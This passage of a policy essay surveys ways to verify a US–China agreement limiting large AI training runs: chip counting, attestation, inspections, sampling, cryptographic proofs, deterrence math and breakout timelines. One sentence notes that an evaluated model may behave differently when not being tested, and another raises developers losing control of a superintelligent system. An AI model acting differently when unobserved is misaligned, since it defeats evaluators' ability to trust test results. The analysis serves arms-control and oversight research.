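In a country with a million such chips, an inventory that was 99 percent complete would miss 10,000, enough for a run three times the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP in three months. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP in that time, the inventory could miss only about 0.3 percent of the chips. If the agreement set its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, an inventory that missed about 3 percent could still rule out a hidden run of that size within 90 days, but 10,000 missing chips could reach the threshold in a little under ten months.

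The same problem arises if monitors find every chip but can't account for all of its use. A million chips provide 2.16 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and the example run needs 21.6 million of them, again 1 percent. The run would need 10 percent of the chip-hours from 100,000 chips. As a country's stock of chips grows, monitors have to account for a larger share of it to rule out a run of the same size.

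Small errors about efficiency may matter even more. If an operator declares that its chips achieve 36 percent of their top speed when they really achieve 40 percent, it can finish its declared work in nine-tenths of the declared time and use the rest for something else. Across a million chips, that is ten times the undeclared compute that the 1 percent inventory error would hide. Baker and colleagues list estimating the best achievable efficiency for a given workload as an unsolved research problem.

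An error of several percent can still be acceptable under a different kind of agreement. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies log the chip-hours, user, model and data of every workload, and publish how they divide their compute. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but claim that additional auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even when companies have strong reasons to cheat. They want to check a large change, such as a cut in the share of compute for improving AI capabilities from 66 to 20 percent, which an error of that size would hardly obscure. But if the error means 6 percent of all compute, it would leave room for six of the 90-day runs in a country with a million chips.

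### Counting and locating chips

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking AI chips instead of relying on finding secret data centers. Their report comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which advocates halting the development of the most advanced AI. They point out that the supply chain for these chips is narrow, so monitors could register them at the factory. Secret data centers could be harder to find because a violator might spread its work across many unremarkable buildings. In a draft international agreement, also from MIRI, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and verify the limits by tracking chips.

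In the simplest version, inspectors visit each data center, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. This needs no new technology, but it does need foreign inspectors inside the buildings.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material, which can stick to pipes or disappear into waste. Inspectors could count the chips inside one building exactly. The error would come mostly from chips that were never in the inventory, because someone bought them before the agreement or smuggled them, and from chips that operators removed from it by giving false reasons. If operators reported 3 percent of a million chips as broken each year, 30,000 chips would leave the inventory annually, and inspectors would have to see them destroyed or keep track of the scrap.

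Monitors could also estimate a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a server. The server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a private key, and the server measures the delay. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers a second, so a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometers away. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because many things can delay a signal. Servers in several countries could narrow down the location without revealing the exact building.

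This evidence depends on the key staying in the chip, because someone who extracted the key could answer from another device while the chip was somewhere else. MIRI's *Summary* of the Scher and Thiergart report, published in 2026, warns that manufacturers did not design current protections to stop an attacker with a state's resources.

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) compares 24 of the nuclear agency's tools with possible AI equivalents. One tool is the itemized list of nuclear material that a facility must submit. The AI equivalent would be a confidential list of every chip, server and piece of networking equipment in a data center. Krawec rates its feasibility as low for now, although Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors could start counting immediately. The two judgments are compatible because the counting is easy, but no international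 body has the authority to demand the lists.

### Satellites, electricity and public records

Satellites can photograph a data center's buildings, cooling equipment and power lines without anyone's permission, and analysts can use the images to estimate how many chips the site could run. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a million chips would need 1,500 megawatts. That is more than most nuclear reactors produce, and a country could hardly hide it. But the 10,000 chips in the example would need only 15 megawatts, which could pass for ordinary industrial demand.

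Satellite pictures also can't show whether chips are training a model or answering customers' questions. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, argues that such unilateral methods can show a state the broad shape of a rival's investment in computing and power, but not the details of its computations. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images as a supplement to stronger evidence.

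Public records have similar limits but cost little to collect. The IAEA gathers news reports, scientific papers, trade announcements and social media posts in a database that updates twice a day, and analysts check the entries by hand. Krawec rates the feasibility of a similar public database for AI as high, because independent researchers could build it without government or company consent. It might reveal a large chip purchase or a sudden change in what a laboratory publishes, though a secret project would presumably leave fewer such traces.

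Power meters inside a data center would provide much better evidence than overhead images of the building. Monitors could use them to check whether chips were idle when the operator said they were, and whether the site's electricity use matched its declared work. Both governments would have to trust the meters, and somebody would have to design, make and install them.

Scher and Thiergart doubt that monitors could reliably identify training from power use alone if a determined state tried to disguise it. Monitors would have a better chance if the host temporarily let them see the code, because they could then learn which patterns of power use go with which kinds of work. Even so, a new training method might produce a pattern they had never seen.

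### Inspecting data centers

Inspectors inside a data center can also look at how its chips are connected. During training, chips constantly exchange corrections to the model's weights. For a model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, one full set of corrections is about 200 gigabytes, while a page of text is only a few kilobytes. A connection fast enough to carry answers to thousands of customers may therefore be much too slow for ordinary training.

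Scher and Thiergart propose using this difference to enforce a limit. Groups of, say, 128 chips could have fast connections among themselves but only slow ones to everything outside. They could still run existing models (inference) but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors would need physical access to check the cables and confirm that nobody changed them, but would not need to see the code. Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the more promising methods and think it would require only minor modifications to existing technology.

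The method works only if training continues to require fast connections. Researchers are developing techniques for training one model across distant sites that exchange data much less often. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that these techniques will work with little loss of efficiency. On that assumption, slow connections would provide less protection, and monitors would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. Scher and Thiergart share the concern and note that several sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each could carry out a large training run together.

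A stricter alternative is to allow only chips that can do inference and nothing else. MIRI's summary notes a growing market for chips that specialize in inference, but says a determined state might train with them anyway. It favors chips deliberately designed to make training impossible, which would have to replace existing ones.

An inspection can show what equipment a site has, but usually not what the equipment computed last month. War on the Rocks notes that monitors could also learn how quickly the host country can mobilize its computing power, where the bottlenecks are, and which facilities support national-security work.

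### Attestation and devices attached to chips

Attestation can let monitors check from a distance what software a chip has been running. When the chip starts, it calculates a fingerprint of the software it is about to load, a short string of characters that changes completely if anyone alters the software. The chip then signs the fingerprint with a private key. A monitor with the matching public key can check the signature and compare the fingerprint with that of an approved program.

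If the approved program also keeps a log of the chip's work, the monitor can have some confidence in the log. A related feature, confidential computing, keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner while the chip works on it. Companies already use some of these features for cybersecurity. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes a start-up, Lucid Computing, that is developing software to reveal to outsiders only whether a chip is training a model.

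Baker and colleagues think that features built into chips could eventually leave the smallest margin of error of any method. But a government that relies on them has to trust the chip's designer and manufacturer, who may be in the rival country. A hidden flaw in one widely used chip could also make millions of the chips' signed reports worthless at once. Baker and colleagues say that states might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Even accurate reports can expose secrets, since a long series of them may reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments.

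The technology has worked in a friendly setting. In August 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) published the results of a test of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite in which neither party had to reveal its secrets to the other. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), the parties first used attestation to approve the code that would run. Google's encrypted model and AVERI's encrypted questions then entered an enclave, an isolated part of a computer that shields its contents from the rest of the system. Only AVERI decrypted and graded the answers. The Singapore AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own private questions.

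This was a real evaluation of a commercial model, and most proposals have not been tested that way. But Google owned the enclave, and both parties wanted the test to succeed. The test also covered only one finished model, so it provided no evidence about how Google was using its other chips.

Governments that distrust each other's chips could instead attach monitoring devices that both sides had examined. A network tap would copy the data passing between chips so that monitors could compare it with the declared work. In another design, a secure processor beside each chip would take snapshots of the chip's memory, and a protective case would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips.

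David (in Somerville) wrote in *Recent work on AI workload verification* (1 December 2026) that the technical tools were still not ready for use. He describes himself as a non-expert, so his opinion alone would carry little weight. But Baker and colleagues had also expected in July 2025 that violators could get around the chip features and attached devices until researchers made substantial progress.

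### Re-running samples of declared work

Monitors can also repeat part of a computation to check its result. During training, a developer regularly saves copies of the model's weights, called checkpoints. The developer would give monitors the code, the data and the checkpoints. Monitors would choose a stretch of the run at random, repeat the calculations from the checkpoint before it, and compare their result with the next checkpoint. If the two match, monitors have good evidence that the declared process produced the model. They also learn how much compute that stretch needed.

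Monitors don't need to repeat much of the recorded work to detect false records. If 1 percent of a country's recorded chip-hours are false entries that conceal other work, 300 random checks have about a 95 percent chance of including at least one of them, whether the country has ten thousand chips or a million. If each check has only a 50 percent chance of exposing a false entry, the chance of exposing at least one falls to 78 percent. Sampling the records cannot detect work that was never recorded.

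Repeating a computation exactly is difficult because chips round off numbers as they add them, and the order of the additions can vary when many chips work in parallel. An honest developer's result may therefore differ slightly from the monitors'. The monitors have to control this variation or allow for it without leaving room for cheating. They also need tests to recognize code or data designed to pass the check while concealing what the computation was for. Baker and colleagues list such tests among the unsolved research problems.

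The larger obstacle is that monitors need the developer's weights, code and data, which may be its most valuable secrets. They would have to do the re-running in a data center that both governments trusted to keep this material secret. Scher and Thiergart call such a data center "a tall order." Harack and colleagues make one central to their plan and think governments could build it within a few years if they tried seriously.

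Re-running work to check it may also get harder as the number of chips grows. Re-running 1 percent of the example run would take a manageable 100 chips for 90 days. Re-running 1 percent of everything a million chips did would take 10,000 chips, enough for the trusted data center to carry out the run that monitors were trying to rule out. Small random samples are therefore much more practical than a fixed percentage.

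At least one company, Amodo, is developing such tools and so has a commercial interest in their use. Amodo argues in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* that verification technology could let both countries slow automated AI development without naive trust. It also says that leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the U.S. government on 28 July 2026 to support work on tools for pacing that development.

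### Interviews and whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project may know things that no sensor at a declared site could detect, such as the existence of another site. Three of the six methods that Baker and colleagues recommend depend on people: whistleblower programs, interviews, and ordinary intelligence work, including spying. These methods have long precedents, and governments could start using them without waiting for new chips. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the UN's scientific advisers, also recommends protecting employees who can confirm or contradict what their employers say about AI development. It warns that developers' own reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

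A secret is harder to keep when more people know it. Suppose each participant has a 1 percent chance of reporting a violation in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one report that year is about 87 percent with 200 participants and about 18 percent with 20. In reality the participants' decisions would not be independent, because the same threats, loyalties or beliefs could keep all of them quiet. A government could also choose people it trusted and watch them closely.

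Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programs and interviews are likely to be effective. Baker and colleagues call their effectiveness unclear, since it depends on how many accomplices there are, how loyal they are and how well they lie. The more cautious view seems better for a state project, because an employee who reports her government to a rival may face a treason charge instead of the legal protection she may have when reporting a company to her government.

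Interviews require the host to let inspectors speak to its staff, preferably without a supervisor in the room. Staff could reveal commercial or military secrets along with any violation, so Baker and colleagues want narrow limits on what staff may report and a private channel for reporting it. They mention better lie detection as a possible aid but warn that governments could abuse it.

Statements from people also produce false alarms. A disgruntled employee may invent a story, and an honest one may misunderstand a project she saw only in part. But statements are very valuable because they can tell inspectors where to look, and because their errors are largely independent of errors in chips and meters.

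### What a cryptographic proof covers

In November 2026 the AI developer Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that proves a particular model produced a particular reply. Anthropic built it with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). The provider first publishes a commitment, which ties it to one set of weights without revealing them. For a given reply, it can then produce a proof that a customer checks against the commitment.

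The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, a model from Meta with about 400 billion weights. Preparing the commitment, which covered roughly 16 million requests, took 39 minutes. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens (short pieces of text) was about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor could check it in about 17 seconds. Producing proofs had an overhead of about 72 times ordinary operation, or 94 times under the heaviest load in the tests.

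A provider could not afford to prove every reply at 72 times the cost of generating it, but proving one in a thousand would add only about 7 percent to its computing costs. If monitors chose at random which replies had to be proved, and did so only after the replies were sent, the provider would not know in advance which ones it could falsify without being caught.

FlashProve proves inference, but the reference agreement concerns training. If proving a training run had the same overhead, the 90-day run would take about 18 years on the same chips. That figure is not a forecast, because training is a different computation and cryptographers keep finding more efficient methods. For now, such proofs are more useful for showing that the model on sale is the one evaluators tested than for verifying training. Anthropic claims only that they "could contribute to a toolkit" for checking limits on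 the pace of AI, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models’ Identities* (2026).

The researchers used Lean, software for checking mathematical proofs, to verify the security of the prototype's protocol and of a slow program that checks the results. Their proofs do not automatically cover the faster program meant for everyday use, and the team does not promise that its paper, formal protocol and working code all match. In *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*, Ticong reports that the test used a version of the model that calculates with whole numbers, and that none of 192 replies from ordinary inference fully matched that version's preferred output. An honest provider would therefore have to run the whole-number version or accept a looser check that proves less.

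A cryptographic proof can generally establish that someone carried out a declared computation on committed data according to a stated rule, assuming that the underlying mathematics is secure and the software implements it correctly. Attestation can support a similar conclusion with much less computation, but it also assumes that the chip works as its maker says and that its key has stayed secret.

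Lawfare describes how the United States and China could use privacy-preserving computation to check each other's compliance without revealing their secrets. One country runs agreed code on its private data, and the other can confirm that the result is valid. Dong, writing at Tsinghua University in Beijing, says in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that modern cryptography can prove to an outsider that something happened without revealing anything about a model's weights or data.

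Cryptographic proofs about some training runs do not show that a country carried out no others. A country could supply valid proofs that a thousand runs followed the rules and still have carried out one more on different chips. To rule out such a run, monitors would have to show that they know about all the country's chips and that the proven runs used nearly all of those chips' time. Both facts depend on physical evidence such as inventories, inspections and power meters, so better cryptography would not correct a 1 percent error in the chip inventory.

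A proof that identifies a model also does not show how the model will behave. Under the INF Treaty, inspectors could distinguish the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which had an identical first stage, by measuring neutrons. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* (2026) points out that a model's weights give no comparable outward sign of whether the model would escalate a conflict or disobey an order. Evaluators can test the model, but it may behave differently when it is not being tested. The reference agreement partly avoids this problem by calling for a declaration of each large run instead of a guarantee about the model.

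### How the four designs compare

Baker and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack and colleagues all start with chips, because chips are physical objects while data and algorithms are easy to copy. The three groups differ mainly in what they expect from governments and technology.

Baker and colleagues reviewed the literature, interviewed 18 experts and worked through how a state might build each verification method. Their design covers only computing that uses thousands of chips for several months. Its six layers are security features in chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and intelligence work. They believe a complete version of each layer could verify compliance by itself, so a violator would have to defeat all six. None of the technical layers exists in complete form. Until they do, states would depend mostly on the three layers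 that involve people, and Baker and colleagues consider the effectiveness of those layers unclear.

Scher and Thiergart reviewed earlier work, consulted experts, and organized their report around three tasks: locating chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that evaluators have tested the right model. They found that most of the methods would need years of research, but they think states could verify many agreements very soon if necessary, because inspectors with enough physical access could substitute for much of the missing technology.

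Harack and colleagues make assumptions that are pessimistic on purpose. They suppose that training across scattered sites will be efficient, that better algorithms will rapidly increase what a given amount of compute can do, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that agreements may have to cover that work too. The report has 27 authors, who do not necessarily agree with every claim in it. It rates several kinds of agreement:

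| Agreement | Verifiable today? | After five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing knowledge of AI risks | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Sharing AI chips | Yes, with political limits | Yes, with political limits |
| Pooling resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detecting and responding to AI emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulating computation in data centers | No | Yes |
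| Regulating AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

The reference agreement belongs in the fifth row, so Harack and colleagues consider it unverifiable today, while Scher and Thiergart are fairly optimistic about even an early agreement. They disagree more about access than about technology. Scher and Thiergart assume strong political will and would send inspectors into data centers. Harack and colleagues assume that some data centers will contain secrets no government would show an inspector, so they think verification must wait for devices that can check the work without exposing it. Harack and colleagues' assumption seems more realistic for military sites, given how governments have treated inspectors in the past, though Scher and Thiergart's might hold for commercial sites or after a frightening accident.

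The hopeful ratings in all three reports are expert judgments, and no one has tested these methods against a state that was trying to cheat. The reports also share authors, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three independent teams would be. Aaron Scher contributed to the Oxford report as well as his own, and Miles Brundage contributed to the Oxford and RAND reports.

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) shares no authors with the other three papers. The Safe AI Forum published it on 24 November 2026, and its 12 authors include Chinese and Western scholars. They start from lessons of past cooperation between the two countries and ask how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims. They describe three complementary approaches, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification. The methods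 vary in maturity, they write, and finding arrangements both countries could accept will take further research, testing and discussion with governments and industry.

As with information barriers for warheads, each government would distrust a monitoring device that only the other's engineers had designed, however well it was built. Joint research could address this by letting engineers from both countries examine and attack the same prototype before either government had to rely on it.

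Without such devices, a complete halt to training would be easier to monitor than the reference agreement. David (in Somerville) suggests that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centers down and checking them with inspectors and satellites. Inspectors can see that a building is dark and drawing almost no power without access to anyone's code. A shutdown would be enormously disruptive, because the same chips serve hospitals, banks and ordinary customers. Undeclared sites would also remain a problem. The unfinished tools would be most valuable for letting the data centers run again while monitors checked what they were doing.

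## Whether states would sign and keep a monitored AI agreement

Two governments will sign an agreement to monitor AI only if each expects to do better with it than without it, and will keep it only while that remains true. Better monitoring can't create this shared interest. Mark Daley, the chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, set out the reference agreement in War on the Rocks. He assumes that the United States and China have such an interest. Whether they do depends largely on what each thinks a lead in AI is worth.

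### Temporary and decisive leads

A country that is six months ahead in AI today may be level with its rival next year. A government that expects this has little to gain from a secret training run. It also has reason to fear a surprise run by its rival, which might force it to mobilize its own laboratories in an emergency. It may well accept an agreement in which each side warns the other before a large run. Daley thinks such an agreement is most plausible when neither government can be certain that a lead will last.

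A government may instead believe that the first country to build a powerful enough system will stay ahead permanently. Advance warning would then help its rival catch up or interfere in time. Daley concedes that a leading country that believed this would have no reason to join, though the country that was behind might welcome the warning.

The deterrence threshold shows how much the second belief demands of monitoring. Suppose a cheater loses 30 if its rival detects the cheating in time to respond. A temporary lead is worth 10 to it and a decisive one 1,000:

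| What the government believes | Average gain from undetected cheating | Detection probability needed |
|---|---|---|
| The lead is temporary | 10 | 25 percent |
| There is a 10 percent chance that it is decisive | 109 | 78 percent |
| The lead is certainly decisive | 1,000 | 97 percent |

The numbers are invented, but the middle row would look similar with many others. If the gain from a decisive lead is large enough, a small chance of it will outweigh everything else in a government's calculation, even if the government isn't convinced that a lead would be decisive.

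History gives some support to this pessimism. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) reviewed past attempts to restrict weapons and concluded that whether states want limits depends most on a weapon's military value. Most successful bans have covered weapons that were not particularly effective.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that governments should be more willing to cooperate if they believe artificial superintelligence would give a decisive lead. Artificial superintelligence means AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly every mental task. If it could defeat a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the data centers before the project was finished. A system able to overpower foreign armies would also be a mortal danger to its own country if its developers lost control of it. Whoever did control it might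 no longer need to answer to voters or courts.

They conclude that the two countries face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back as long as the other does, and races only because it expects the other to race. That makes monitoring easier, because it only has to reassure governments that already want to comply.

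Whether a government would sign and keep the agreement depends heavily on how dangerous it thinks its own project would be. Suppose it values winning at 1,000 and losing control at -2,000. If it puts the chance of losing control at 40 percent, it expects to lose 200 by racing in secret and doesn't need to be deterred. If it puts the chance at 20 percent, it expects to gain 400, and deterring it would require a 93 percent chance of detection. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is, and leaders who trust their own engineers may choose the lower figure.

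Fear of an accident can also weaken deterrence. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in AI development between a leading country and a follower. In one version, an open race has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. If the follower cheats early in the pause, the leader would rather let it go ahead than restart its own program and make the danger worse. The follower can predict this, so the threat to restart doesn't deter it, however good the monitoring is. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

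States that expect a lead in AI to be decisive may be wrong. James Fearon, a political scientist, argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that nuclear powers will remain vulnerable to one another even with advanced AI. An attacker would have to destroy nearly all of its rival's weapons at once, using a plan it could never test, while the rival could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and find other ways to deliver them. If Fearon is right, even a country with a huge lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. It might still gain a great deal economically, but the prize would be worth less than 1,000.

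In the same volume, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends on what leaders believe, whether or not it is true. A government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may still cheat or attack. Monitoring can't correct this belief directly, because it can show how much compute the rival is using but not what the resulting system would do in a war.

### An alarm during a three-month training run

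An alarm is useful only if detection and response together take less time than the violator needs to gain an advantage. Governments usually had years to detect a missile program and respond, but the example run from the previous section, which uses 10,000 chips, lasts only 90 days.

Suppose an operator starts such a run on declared chips the day after a routine check and records it as something else. At the next check, the secretariat notices that the records don't match. It spends ten days asking for an explanation and 15 arranging and making a visit, and the other government takes 30 days to decide what to do. In this invented timetable, how often the secretariat checks the records makes a large difference:

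| Records checked | Alarm | Decision | Time left in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 90 days | Day 90 | Day 145 | None |
| Every 30 days | Day 30 | Day 85 | 5 days |
| Continuously | Day 1 | Day 56 | 34 days |

The decision would probably take longer than thirty days. The United States left the INF Treaty six years after it first complained privately about Russia's banned cruise missile.

A hidden site would be worse, because it would supply no records. If intelligence agencies had a 10 percent chance of finding it each month, they would have about a 27 percent chance of finding it within three months. That seems just enough to deter a government that believes leads are temporary. But because the response takes 55 days, the agencies would have to find the site in the first 35 days, and they would have only about a 12 percent chance of doing that.

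Even after a prompt alarm, the injured government can't produce a comparable model at once. If it starts its own 90-day run on day 56, it will finish on day 146, 56 days after the violator. A government that thinks leads are temporary can probably accept that delay, but one that thinks they are decisive may not feel able to wait, and might consider sabotage or an attack on the data center.

Once the training run ends, the violation is very hard to undo. The Soviet Union could publicly dismantle the Krasnoyarsk radar, but a model with 100 billion weights is a file of about 200 gigabytes, small enough for a portable drive. A violator could hand over one copy, or delete it in front of inspectors, and keep another. Daley writes that a system that detects a run only after someone has trained and copied the model provides "information, not a warning." Stopping the run early helps only partly, because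 the developer saves checkpoints during training and could resume from one on other chips.

The information may still be useful. The violator needs chips to run the model, and many to run it at scale, so other countries can still restrict its supply. Breakout time also includes the period after the training run, when the model has to produce something, such as better weapons or a faster research program, before its owner has a military advantage. If producing it takes a year, an alarm on day 90 leaves plenty of time to respond.

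Daley's remedies are attestation during training, a fast procedure for challenging suspicious activity, and penalties that the parties agree on in advance, from extra inspections to the loss of market access. Agreeing on penalties early could save most of the 30 days in the example. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers agreements enforced through devices built into AI hardware, and judges an agreement's stability by how much the first country to break it would improve its chance of winning. If monitoring is nearly immediate, a violator would have perhaps a few hours to do something decisive. This would remove much of the temptation to cheat using chips that carry the devices, but not using other chips.

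### Why the time to respond shrinks

Countries keep installing chips while an agreement is in force. A run that takes a violator 90 days on 10,000 chips could take about 45 days on 20,000. An agreement can therefore pass the timing test when governments sign it and fail a few years later, even if neither side has broken it.

Gan studies this effect in a pause during which both countries stop improving their AI but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind. If it cheated at the start, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's level, because it would rely at first mainly on ideas that spread from the leader, and this help fades as the gap closes. But Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, so if the follower complied for a year before cheating, it would need only 8.6 months to catch up, and after two years only 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries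 would not have changed.

His example also includes the incentive to cheat. Each country gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it cheats successfully, and 1.0 in an open race. A cheater gains 0.7 if it succeeds and loses 1.5 if it is caught, so deterrence requires about a 32 percent chance of detection. This is a modest threshold, since two out of three secret programs would still succeed if anyone tried them. But monitors have to reach it before the follower catches up, and they have less and less time, so the monthly chance of detection has to rise from about 3 percent at the start to more than 6 percent after two years.

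More frequent detection costs more, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from the agreement. In the example, they reach that limit after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation could last 31.8 of the planned 36 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement could not begin. If both countries also promised to do the same safety research, and monitors checked that too, compliance would be more valuable and the period would extend from 18.9 to about 25 months.

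The result is worse for closely matched countries. If their AI is equally capable and any lead is immediately decisive, no amount of monitoring will deter cheating, because the other country would have no time to respond. If a country instead needed a lead worth 12 months of full-speed progress to win, the agreement could last about a year.

Gan says these figures illustrate a scenario and are not estimates, and that he had no evidence to guide some of the values he assigns to winning and surviving. The model also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In his main scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of AI first. The more reliable lesson is that the growth of compute determines how long an agreement can last. With compute doubling every three months, the 18.9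 months fall to 10.9. Governments that wanted a long pause would therefore have good reason to limit the number of new chips as well as their use.

### Why compute ages as a measure of capability

A limit on training compute restricts one input to a model as a proxy for what the model can do. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. The estimate used models released up to 2023, and the pace may have changed since.

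If this trend continued, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP when an agreement began would need about 1.25 × 10^25 two years later. A developer could then train it without declaring the run, which would be far below a 10^26 FLOP threshold. Daley describes this as a compliant run producing the result the threshold was meant to prevent.

The parties could lower the threshold, but that would make monitoring harder. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,000 of the example chips for 90 days, or 3.2 percent of a national stock of a million. A run of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP takes about 4,000. If the country's total compute had also doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, this smaller run would use about 0.025 percent of it. Monitors would then have to account for 99.97 percent of the country's compute, up from 97 percent.

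Capability can also grow without another large training run. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before they answer, and they often do better when given more compute to do so. Daley notes that this can add new abilities after training has ended. A developer can also cheaply obtain some of a stronger model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

Compute spent on running models matters even more if the models do AI research. A company could run thousands of copies of an existing model as researchers. A treaty that counted only training compute would miss that work, even though it might advance AI more than a declared training run. Concern about models doing AI research was behind the July 2026 appeal to the U.S. government. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed it, according to the Institute for Progress, a think tank.

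Daley still defends training compute as a near-term measure, since a large run requires chips, electricity and coordination, and produces evidence before anyone uses the model. He expects negotiators will have to keep changing what they monitor. They could schedule regular reviews of the compute threshold, or have it fall by a fixed proportion each year unless both governments agreed otherwise. Reviews let them use new evidence, but each one reopens the negotiation, and either side can block a change that would hurt it. An automatic reduction avoids this deadlock, but if the threshold falls faster than training methods improve, the agreement will soon cover ordinary commercial models.

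IFP proposes a different kind of threshold, for which analysts would specify the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed it, the government would encourage the company to shift chips and staff toward safety research or toward spreading existing AI. Such a threshold is closer to what people are worried about than a count of operations, but it would be harder to verify because monitors would have to know what the research was for.

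*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check limits on research itself, grouped by whether they find covert projects, watch declared high-risk organizations, check how declared chips are used, or keep the technology from spreading. It ranks the methods within each group by informal judgment of their likely effectiveness and their drawbacks, such as the loss of privacy. Limits on research would go out of date more slowly than a compute threshold, but they would require monitors to look at people and ideas, which governments and companies are even less willing to expose than their data centers.

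### How secrecy and doubt can feed each other

Daley argues that the usual difficulties of verification make one another worse for AI. The host fears that monitors will learn too much, so it limits what they can see. The monitoring government then becomes less sure that the host is complying. That government's domestic critics use this doubt to demand a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and increases the host's fear.

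Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can leave less room for an agreement. Software that can find a prohibited run in a set of power readings can also use them to estimate when a laboratory will finish its next model. The monitoring government can store the readings and analyze them again five years later with newer AI, so the host has to consider what a future system might infer from them. The host will tend to assume the worst and withhold data that is harmless today.

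Daley's first remedy is filterability, which would let the host check how monitors handled its information. Engineers would test how much secret information leaks when monitors ask repeated questions or combine the answers with other data. This addresses the host's fear only for information that passes through the agreed channels. A host can confirm that monitors kept only a yes or no answer, but it can't know what the rival's intelligence agencies will infer by combining that answer with satellite pictures. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leakage in six narrow verification tasks, and he accepts that it doesn't show the method would work for a whole agreement against a hostile state.

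Filtering may also increase doubt, because critics who already distrust the agreement could point out that the inspectors saw only a green light. To answer them, Daley's second remedy would have experts try to defeat the monitoring under conditions both sides had agreed on beforehand. The experts would disclose who paid for the work, have others repeat it, and publish the results with their margins of error while keeping the methods secret. To defeat the agreement, a critic would then need evidence that a loophole mattered rather than just an imagined loophole.

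The test-ban debates suggest that this would help less than hoped. The dispute over decoupling, for instance, continued after an official American panel had judged the most extreme estimate unrealistic. Daley's example of successful joint testing is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. The U.S. Senate still rejected the treaty in 1999, and opponents cited doubts about verification. Joint testing gave negotiators workable methods to agree on, but it did not persuade senators who disliked the treaty.

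Governments have sometimes reversed Daley's loop without new technology. Both superpowers wanted the INF Treaty, so the United States reduced its inspection demands when it saw that they would expose its own factories. The loop is therefore most likely to prevent an agreement when people whose consent is necessary would rather not have one. Daley claims only that his remedies would slow the loop.

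Some of the testing he recommends has begun. Amodo reports that it is building a trial system that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia chips. It also describes a test site at Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team decides how to attack the monitoring tools and publishes the results, including failures. This gives the team some independence from the company whose tools it is testing. But a Chinese general would have little reason to trust a Western test, and Daley suggests parallel national or unofficial exercises only as a start.

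### The case for refusing to negotiate

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject AI arms control altogether. Michaela Dodge is a scholar at the National Institute for Public Policy, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded several semiconductor companies. They argue that an agreement would bind the United States but not China, because American courts and agencies would enforce it while the Communist Party would make sure that Chinese laboratories ignored it. They add that China is behind in the most advanced models and chips, so it would gain by slowing everyone else while it tried to speed up.

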